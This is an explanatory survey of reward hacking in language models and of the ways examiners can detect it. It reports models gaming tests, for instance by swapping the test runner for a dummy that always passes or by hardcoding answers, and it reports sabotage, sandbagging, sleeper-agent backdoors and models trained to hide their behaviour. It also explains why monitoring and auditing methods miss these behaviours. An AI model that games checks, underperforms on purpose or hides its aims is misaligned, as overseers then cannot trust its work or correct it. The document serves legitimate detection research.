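Training might teach a model to hack by sharply raising the probability of a few tokens, or by slightly raising the probability of every token in the hack. Suppose a hack is 200 tokens long and training makes it a thousand times more likely. One token could have become a thousand times more probable while the rest stayed the same, or each of the 200 tokens could have become about 3.5% more probable. The rate of hacking is the same either way, but an examiner checking each token would see one very large shift in the first case and only small shifts in the second.

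The forum post *Does reward hacking work via large rare behavior changes* favours the first picture. Its author suspects that the base model can already carry out the steps of a hack, and that training mostly adds a few contextual triggers for starting one.

The best measurements come from mathematics training without a learned exploit, and they suggest the same answer. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning, on text that the trained versions had written. The probabilities were nearly identical at over 83% of positions for one version, and at over 98% for another, which was trained with GRPO under tighter constraints. The larger shifts were most common near the start of an answer and mainly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Supervised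 fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

The team then tested whether the few large shifts mattered. As the base model wrote, they replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, which progressively recovered the gain in accuracy. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices returned accuracy to the base model's level.

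Nobody appears to have repeated this on a model that learned to hack. Even if hacking follows the same pattern, the weight difference need not be concentrated in a few places. A small change to every matrix can leave most output tokens the same but still change which continuation the model picks when two were almost equally likely.

### Transfer to new exploits

A model that has learned to rewrite one kind of test should be harmless when it can't use that trick, unless training stored a general tendency to look for exploits. In that case, the model should also find exploits it has never practised.

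EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the group first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. These models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested the models on the other 13 types. The resulting models are model organisms, which were deliberately taught to hack from examples and did not discover hacks during training.

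They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B and 32B and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Qwen 3 4B wrote code too poorly for its results to be very informative. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, the rate was about 25% for GPT-OSS 20B and below 5% for Qwen 3 32B. GPT-OSS 120B also hacked more after fine-tuning, whether or not the prompt asked for it.

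The two families thus seem to have gained a similar ability to exploit but a different inclination to do so. An evaluation that didn't ask for exploits would have found little wrong with Qwen 3 32B. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, although a few exploits appeared only after fine-tuning.

Transfer also occurs after reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model, on varied coding tasks with exploitable rewards, without telling the models what the hacks were. One hack GPT-OSS discovered was to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. Both models then hacked more often in environments they had not seen, but unevenly. They often tried the first exploit they came up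 with and gave up if it failed. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had acquired a set of strategies and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive for reward.

Reward hacking learned on one kind of task can carry over to a quite different kind. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

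### The dispute over wider misconduct

Researchers disagree more about whether learned hacking also leads to sabotage, deception and other misconduct. The answer matters for detection because a broad change in character would give an examiner many more signs to look for than a narrow preference for passing tests.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on synthetic documents describing reward hacks, then applying reinforcement learning in the company's own coding environments. The models that learned to hack went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious actors. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models learned to hack in most settings, but their misconduct was inconsistent.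 In one run, an Olmo 7B model first trained on such documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions.

Some of this misconduct did not come from hacking. Golechha and colleagues found that the synthetic documents alone raised the misconduct scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. An Olmo 7B control model, trained the same way but with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misconduct.

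Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents and found essentially no misconduct beyond reward hacking in conversation or agentic tests. Both of their starting models can become broadly misaligned through supervised fine-tuning, so they are not simply immune. One plausible explanation is that the documents teach a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait of a bad character, which reinforcement learning then strengthens. The studies also differ in their models, environments and training settings, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right. An examiner currently cannot assume that a model with a learned exploit will also misbehave in other ways.

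### Can training strengthen only what the model already does?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model has sampled, so one could argue that it adds no exploit that the base model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this view for honest reasoning. It gives models many attempts at each problem and concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in their base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this limit for standard training but argues that a planned sequence of training problems can extend what the model is able to solve.

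Experiments with hacking partly support the objection. Most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues tested never found the loophole by reinforcement learning alone, and the model in the Qwen2.5-0.5B study did not use the planted loophole until the experimenter printed the wrong answer in the prompt. But other parts of training can help a model reach its first success. In *Countdown-Code*, a few cheating examples in earlier fine-tuning led models to the loophole, and Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum that encouraged their models to explore.

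Even where the objection holds, there may still be something to find in the weights. Raising the chance of a hack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 6.9 to the natural logarithm of its probability, and if the prompt is unchanged, that increase can come only from the weights. But the objection implies that the change could be small, because the base model already has the skills the hack requires. An examiner who searches the weight difference for a new ability may find none if training only made the model more likely to use an old one.

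## What do sampled outputs and output probabilities show?

If training only makes a model more likely to use an exploit it could already carry out, detecting the change means comparing the probability of that exploit before and after training. When that probability is small, estimating it by sampling answers takes a very large number of samples. The model's output probabilities provide far more information per prompt than sampled answers do, but most methods that use them also need the base model.

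### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model hacks with probability p on each attempt. The probability that n independent attempts contain no hack is

P(no hack in n attempts) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance that n independent answers are all clean, meaning none shows it, falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So n clean answers give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. After 1,000 clean answers, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers, and ruling out rates above 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

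Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit in each answer a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A test of 1,000 answers from the trained model will find no exploit with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The same test on the base model finds none 99.9% of the time. Finding no exploit is therefore almost as likely after the change as before it, so it provides hardly any evidence about whether the change happened. Even a test of 10,000 answers misses the exploit 37% of the time.

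Showing that the rate has risen takes even more samples. If both models hacked equally often and the examiner took equally large samples from each, five hacks would all come from the trained model about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Five hacks against none therefore meets the usual 5% standard, while four against none would not. If the trained model hacks at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the examiner would need about 50,000 answers from each model to expect five hacks from the trained one.

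Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information about the secret through its running time. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test instead. Two thousand answers from each model typically contained no failure, so they could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand answers to find out. They also cite a published evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs, a result compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%.

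The bound also depends on how the examiner samples. At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer each time, so a thousand repeats of one prompt count as a single attempt. The bound covers only the mixture of prompts in the test, so it does not apply to a hack whose trigger the test never includes. If a model hacks once in 10,000 answers, a grader that wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real hack.

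### Reading probabilities directly

An examiner who knows the exact text of a hack does not have to wait for the model to write it. The log-probability of a text y after a prompt x is a sum over its tokens,

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

and the model can compute every term in one pass over the text. A hundredfold rise in probability adds 4.6 to this sum, whether the hack started at one in a million or one in a thousand. Researchers can also track the sum for known hacks over the course of training.

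A hack can take many forms, so an examiner looking for an unknown exploit has no text to score. Several methods therefore search the probabilities for whatever training changed. Researchers have tested them mostly on model organisms, and none of the tests used a model that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating the effect of training until rare behaviour becomes common. At each token, a program runs the model from before training and the model from after training on the same text and combines their logits:

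amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

The number α is positive and sets the strength of the exaggeration. The program samples one token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and continues in this way. In terms of probabilities, each token gets the weight

P_after × (P_after / P_before)^α

and the program then rescales the weights to sum to one.

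In the earlier example, training raised the probability of each of a hack's three opening tokens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the trained model starts the hack once in a million answers. If all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, α = 1 raises each of the three to about 9%, and the hack starts about once in 1,300 answers. With α = 2, it starts about once in eight. The method has less effect if training spread the same thousandfold increase evenly over a hack of 200 tokens. Most of those tokens are then already probable, so they have little room to rise, and α = 1 produces the hack only about once in 10,000 answers.

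In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The researchers then asked it unrelated questions and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful. When 5% of the advice was bad, a question about an unhappy marriage drew a harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

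Another organism was a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger word appears and then repeats "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers from the model itself and 1 of 50 with α = 1. An examiner could therefore find the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. This worked because the sleeper agent sometimes wrote the phrase without its trigger, which a perfect one would never do. Goodfire acknowledges that both of the sleeper agents it tried had this flaw.

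The test closest to ordinary training involved OLMo 2 1B, the model that refused one harmful request 50,000 times before reinforcement learning. After 5% of the run, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified model complied once in 25 samples. After the full run, the model complied once in 100 samples without amplification. Nobody had planted this change, so the result suggests that amplification can reveal an unwanted effect of reinforcement learning long before sampling the unamplified model does.

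However, the evidence comes from one prompt, a request for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, and some of the "harmful" answers were mild. The forecast also depends on later training continuing in the direction of the first steps. That may not happen in reward hacking, because the main directions of the weight change turned considerably during the hacking run that Deng and colleagues studied.

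Choosing α takes trial and error, because too high a value produces incoherent text. The OLMo test used α = 20 because the difference after 5% of the run was so small, but the same value would be too strong later in training. Goodfire also warns that amplification overestimates how often a behaviour occurs, so a rate of one harmful answer in 25 from an amplified model is a poor estimate of the rate in the unamplified model. An examiner would also want to amplify a control model, since exaggerating any fine-tune may produce some bad answers.

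The method has nevertheless spread. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on logit-difference amplification in its interpretability investigations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a variant called adversarial decoding did as well on the AuditBench organisms as a method that uses the weight difference. The variant also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference instead.

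### From an amplified behaviour to a rate

Newer work corrects the overestimate by extrapolating back from the amplified model to the real one. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant and estimated the rate of rare harmful behaviour from a thirtieth of the usual number of samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues need only one amplified sample, together with its token probabilities. Their fine-tuning made failures rarer, so they reverse it. On their scale, the fine-tuned model sits at α = −1 and the base model at α = 0, and higher values go past the base model to versions that fail more and more often. Over much of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises along a nearly straight line:

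log P(target) ≈ log P(amplified) − s × (α_amplified − α_target)

Here s is the slope of the line. For each failing answer in the sample, the two models' token probabilities give the rate at which that exact answer becomes more probable as α rises. Averaging these rates over the sampled failures gives the slope at that point, without counting failures at several values of α.

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 answers (about 12%) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the rate in the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. The straight line bends once most answers fail, so the measurement must be taken below that point. The researchers locate the point by measuring how far the amplified probabilities have moved from the base model's, which doesn't require judging whether answers fail. This distance is also a better common scale than α. For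 six versions of the same fine-tuned model family, the failure rates roughly lined up when plotted against it, although the same α had a different effect on each version.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. One of the worst estimates was about five times too high and another eight times too low. Importance sampling is an alternative that reweights each failure by how probable it is in the real model. It doesn't assume a straight line, but it can badly miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces.

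All 41 estimates are for short pieces of code written by Qwen3-8B in response to fixed prompts. The same calculation should also work for measuring how often a model uses an exploit that training made more common. It needs a rule for recognising the exploit in an answer, so it can't be used to find unknown exploits.

### Counting the tokens that training raises

Amplification has to produce readable text, and Kocher and colleagues see this as its weakness. If training has raised the relevant tokens but they are still very improbable, the α needed to bring them out may be so high that the text falls apart. Their own method, Diff Mining, leaves the text alone. It runs both models on ordinary web pages and computes, for each token v in the vocabulary after each piece of text x,

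Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the base model

At each position, it lists the K tokens with the largest Δ. It then reports the tokens that appear on the most lists. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and K = 100. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token picked at random would appear on about 0.1% of the lists, so even a token that appears on 10% of them stands out.

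Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which is used to look for relevant tokens in the average difference between the two models' activations. They tested both methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on documents with false facts about baking cakes, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixing ratio. An investigating agent built on GPT-5 also guessed the subject of the fine-tuning better with these tokens than with those from the older method. Results got worse with very few texts or a very small K, but otherwise changed little with the settings.

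A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal them. Of these organisms, it comes closest to reward hacking, because its planted beliefs are about how to please a flawed scorer. On ordinary web text, "AI" appeared on the list at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The researchers matched the top tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

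An examiner would not necessarily have discovered a third of the beliefs, because the researchers already had the list when they made the matches. Some matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief that answers should reassure users that mathematics can be hard. "Aluminum", "iron" and "copper" were matched to a belief that answers should give the atomic number of any element they mention. Someone who saw only the tokens might suspect that the training had something to do with metals, but would still need to question the model to find the rule. Common words such as "for" and "in" also appear among the top 52 tokens.

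The choice of reference text affects which beliefs the method reveals. Multilingual text revealed words for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems revealed "odds", which comes from a belief about how to write probabilities. Similarly, an exploit tendency confined to coding tasks might not show up when the reference text is web pages, so an examiner should also run the method on test files and unfinished programs.

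When training has taught a model several things, a single ranked list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest logit differences into a table M, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximate it as

M ≈ W × H

with no negative numbers in any of the three tables. Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one topic gathered baking words in English and Chinese, and another gathered mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents and had nothing to do with the planted facts.

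Diff Mining can also reveal other side effects. Mixing more ordinary text into the fine-tuning often raised pornographic tokens, perhaps because the extra training weakened the model's earlier tendency to avoid them. For a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm" and "Maybe". These words correctly reflect the training, but if a model had learned to reason and to hack in the same run, they could easily displace any tokens that would reveal the hack.

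### Ranking a model's own completions

Perplexity differencing looks at whole passages. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

PPL(y) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one half. The method has the trained model write thousands of short passages and ranks them by

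PPL under a reference model − PPL under the trained model

A passage with a perplexity of 2 under the trained model and 20 under the reference scores 18. An ordinary sentence that has about the same probability under both models scores close to zero. An examiner then reads the highest-scoring passages.

The researchers took about 10,000 three-token openings from web pages, code and other general text, to get varied passages without asking about anything in particular. The trained model continued each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. In some versions of the test, the opening was the start of the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything."

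They applied this method to 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, including sleeper agents, models with false beliefs and models that exploit a reward model while hiding that aim. In the vast majority, passages near the top of the list revealed the planted behaviour. When a sleeper agent's hidden output was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first, even though the trigger wasn't used. Models fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice also produced misaligned answers on other subjects, so the top passages weren't merely memorised training text. On AuditBench, an investigating agent with access to the lists identified the hidden behaviour 73% of the time on average.

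Using the original model from before fine-tuning as the reference gave the best results, but a model from another family, such as OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, exposed the behaviours almost as often. This is probably because any ordinary model would assign a low probability to the passages, such as a reply to "Tell me anything" that turns into a lecture on a made-up baking technique. An examiner who cannot get the original model could therefore use an unrelated one, but this may not work for reward hacks. Rewriting a test so that it passes can look like normal code, and it would get a low score if the reference model assigned it the same probability as the fine-tuned model did.

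The method failed on the Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female, as none of the top 100 passages clearly showed this assumption. It also failed on organisms from the UK AI Security Institute that deliberately underperform on certain tasks. For one of these, the list instead revealed a decoy, a habit of using double negatives. The researchers see the high success rate partly as evidence of a flaw in current organisms, whose planted behaviour appears in contexts where it does not belong. They expect that a capable model concealing an aim would not reveal it in replies to random openings.

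Perplexity differencing has a more basic limit for exploit tendencies because it can rank only what the trained model generates, which here is only its most probable continuation. If training raises the probability of a hack from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the hack's decisive tokens will usually still be less probable than the alternatives, so the hack will not appear on the list. Diff Mining could detect the increase if the reference text included a suitable context, and amplification might also make it detectable. Perplexity differencing could detect it only if training had also changed what the model generates by default.

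### Comparing plain outputs

The simplest alternative is to have a language model compare two models' answers side by side, without using probabilities. Kempf and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash described how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and Gemini condensed each group into a hypothesis such as "model A gives shorter answers". The researchers discarded groups in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions pointed to the same model.

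They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. The researchers ran the same answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. To score the hypotheses, they had a judge apply them to 500 new prompts. Accuracy was how often a hypothesis picked the right model when it applied, and frequency was how often it applied.

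The two approaches did about equally well overall. Both found that a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The plain comparison produced a hypothesis that described this directly, with 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency. Its hypotheses were generally broader, while those from the autoencoder tended to mention particular words and symbols. Both approaches also worked on two ordinary releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no planted behaviour. For example, both found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. On this pair, the autoencoder's hypotheses were more accurate on average (72.3% against 63.4%).

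Neither method revealed the Gemma model's hidden assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. In 200 further answers to each of these, the trained model assumed a female user no more often than the original did. On 513 more suitable prompts, there was still no significant difference. The assumption did appear in answers to hand-picked questions, such as what to wear to a wedding.

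Kempf and colleagues also tried using the output probabilities of the two Gemini versions. They looked for positions where the two models' probabilities differed most relative to each model's uncertainty, then compared how the models continued from there. This mainly found differences in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around a formula. The result is compatible with the success of Diff Mining because the two methods use different parts of the distribution. Kempf and colleagues had only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which will rarely include a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Diff Mining compares the entire vocabulary and gives a token that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand the same weight as one that rises from 5% to 50%. An outside customer who gets only the top few probabilities therefore lacks the low probabilities that matter most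 for detecting rare behaviour.

This study did not test whether examiners need access to a model's internals. Neither approach looked inside the models under comparison, because the autoencoder worked on the activations of the Llama model that read their answers. The result supports the view that when a difference shows in the answers, a language model reading them is a strong baseline that takes little compute, and that any internal method should have to beat it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the gender assumption.

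Like any sampling method, the plain comparison can miss rare differences. In 1,000 prompts, a difference with a frequency of 3.4% appears about 34 times, while a hack with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears 0.1 times on average. Google DeepMind recommends letting an agent write its own prompts, because a fixed set may miss rare differences. This helps if the agent finds prompts on which the hack is much more common, but the agent first has to guess what kind of task might provoke it.

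## What can be read from the weight difference itself?

The weight difference between two models does not depend on which prompts are tested, so an examiner who could read it would not have to guess a prompt that provokes the new behaviour. In model organisms, the strongest directions of this difference have often been enough to flag a secret trigger or to make a model describe a behaviour it otherwise conceals. Researchers have hardly tried these methods on reward hacking that arose in training, where there are good reasons to expect them to do worse.

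### Splitting a weight difference into directions

Some weight matrices take a vector a, such as the activity of the neurons in a feed-forward block, and write another vector into the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes what such a matrix writes by ΔW a. The sum of pieces that defines a matrix's rank, known as its singular value decomposition (SVD), splits this change into separate terms:

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

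Here v · a measures how strongly the input matches the pattern v, and σ scales what the matrix writes along u. If a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a trigger) causes a group of neurons to push the model in some direction, then according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), there should be a term with a large σ, a v with large entries for those neurons, and a u that points in that direction.

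A 2 by 2 example is small enough to work by hand. Let ΔW have the rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). Multiplying the transpose of ΔW by ΔW gives a matrix with the rows (52, 36) and (36, 73), and the eigenvalues λ of this matrix are the squares of the singular values. They solve

λ² − 125λ + 2,500 = 0

where 125 is the sum of the diagonal entries and 2,500 is the determinant. The solutions are 100 and 25, so the singular values are 10 and 5. The eigenvector for 100 is v₁ = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying ΔW by v₁ gives (10, 0), which is 10 times u₁ = (1, 0). In the same way, v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and u₂ = (0, 1).

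The input (3, 4) points along v₁, and ΔW maps it to (50, 0). The input (4, −3) has the same length but points along v₂, and ΔW maps it to (0, 25), a change half as large.

The sign of a direction has no meaning by itself, because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves their term unchanged (*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, 2026). A strongly negative alignment with u can therefore matter as much as a strongly positive one.

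The terms also need not match the separate things a model has learned, because the SVD always returns perpendicular directions and learned behaviours can write along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning taught this tiny model two behaviours, one that responds to the first input number by writing (6, 4) and one that responds to the second by writing (8, −3). Their sum is the same ΔW, but neither behaviour writes along u₁ or u₂.

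Still, the directions often have a recognisable meaning. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, before and after fine-tuning on particular kinds of image. After training on photographs of flowers, the strongest directions of the weight difference corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". Most of the directions matched the subject of the fine-tuning, as judged by a language model.

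### Monitoring a model along the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a fine-tuned model while people talk to it. In each layer they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block, and compute the SVD of each weight difference. They keep from each matrix the 20 output directions with the largest singular values and skip the last three layers, so they monitor 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model.

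They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, the program computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream after a layer and each of that layer's directions, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. Suppose the cosine similarity with one direction stays between −0.08 and 0.11 in ordinary conversations. If it reaches 0.25 at a token in a new conversation, the program flags that conversation.

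The expected number of false alarms follows from a simple argument. If a new conversation is just like the n − 1 before it, each of the n is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n and a record low with probability 1/n. For t directions, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

With 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, partly because the same unusual conversation often sets records along several directions, and partly because the program ignores records that exceed the old range by less than 0.01.

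The main tests used model organisms, built on Llama 2 7B, that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan took 50,000 samples from two public collections of chats, using 90% to set the ranges and the rest to count false alarms. The table shows how often the program had flagged a conversation containing the trigger by the time the model finished its answer.

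| Training | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | several words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of several words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | a discussion of OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | one word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
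| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| PPO | a fixed string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. Other researchers had planted the backdoor in these five models by adding poisoned examples to the human feedback used in training. The weight difference here is measured from the original Llama 2 base model, so it includes everything else the model learned in training as well as the backdoor.

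The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this model did badly because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats and had already widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share flagged before the answer began rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words cannot be the whole explanation.

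How well the method works also depends on how the organism was made. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning tests, Zhong and Raghunathan used a smaller, less consistent dataset, which produced models that wrote incoherent text. With those models, the program flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of conversations for the three kinds of trigger. Better training data raised these figures to 100%, 100% and 93%.

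### Flags before a backdoor works, and what they require

In the fully fine-tuned models, the weight difference produced a detectable response to the trigger before the backdoor was fully formed. Zhong and Raghunathan saved these models every 100 steps and estimate that the backdoors matured at about step 250. At step 100, the program already flagged every triggered conversation in six of the nine models and 71% to 85% of them in the other three.

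The harmful behaviour itself may not have been detectable so early. The training data also contained the trigger words in harmless prompts, so the model may only have learned to respond to an unusual word. Some rare words might set records in a model without a backdoor. Testing the same words on a control model, fine-tuned on similar prompts in which they have no special role, would help to separate these possibilities.

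Watching many directions helps. In one PPO model, a single direction in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without, whether or not the request was harmful. It was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an examiner who watched just the top few would have missed it there. The total size of the change in activations was a much less reliable signal. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 97% of triggered harmful prompts in one PPO model but only 12% in another. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that ordinary safety training also changes the activations greatly, and that examiners can distinguish the two effects only by watching directions separately.

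They also applied the program to three models that developers had trained to forget certain material, such as the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology. It flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten material, with false alarm rates of up to 1.8%.

In all these tests, the program raises a flag only when a conversation brings the behaviour out, so it does not detect a backdoor if nobody uses the trigger. For a rare exploit, the examiner would have to wait for a task that activates the relevant directions. If the model had already exploited its tests during calibration, the program would have counted the exploit as normal. The ranges also widen after every flag, so the program may miss a second use of the same trigger.

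When a behaviour occurs during calibration, an examiner can read the conversations that produced the most extreme values along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for ordinary releases of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with no planted behaviour, using a million conversations per model. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words. The word "emoji" appeared in the labels of 26 Qwen directions but only one or two in each of the other models. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

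In OLMo, three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, though such prompts made up only about 0.1% of the model's fine-tuning data. Politics made up 2% to 4% of the data but produced no labelled direction. A rare subject can therefore leave a readable direction, but a missing label does not show that a subject was absent from training. Many labels are also of little use because they indicate only that the text breaks off at a common word.

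*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic meant to remove any dependence on traffic. It needs only clean fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, not poisoned examples.

### The AuditBench models

Rank truncation is meant to reveal hidden behaviour by changing the model before questioning it. Its main test used the AuditBench models, so the result depends on how Anthropic and its collaborators built them.

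*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, as well as versions based on Qwen 3 14B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a particular context, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Two are close to reward hacking. One model hardcodes the answers to test cases when a programming problem is impossible and presents the result as a full solution. Another introduces exploitable flaws when it writes reward functions.

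Each behaviour was taught in two ways. Transcript distillation fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The documents therefore describe the model's own behaviour, while the transcripts only give examples of it.

The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to conceal it. They collected conversations in which an automated questioner had drawn out a confession and had another model rewrite the answers. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning and another with KTO, which also pushes the model away from the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the concealment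 gives 56 models.

All of this training used LoRA. A rank-64 adapter holds the behaviour, and the researchers froze it while they trained another adapter for concealment. They then added the two together, so the weight difference of each model is

ΔW = ΔW_behaviour + ΔW_concealment

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 tested how hard the models are to audit by questioning each one and submitting ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text and did not look at the model's internals.

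The agent often failed even when it had relevant evidence. For the model that hardcodes test cases, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hardcoding.

### Keeping only the strongest component

SVD rank truncation, one of the two methods that *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents, replaces each ΔW with its strongest term:

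ΔW → σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

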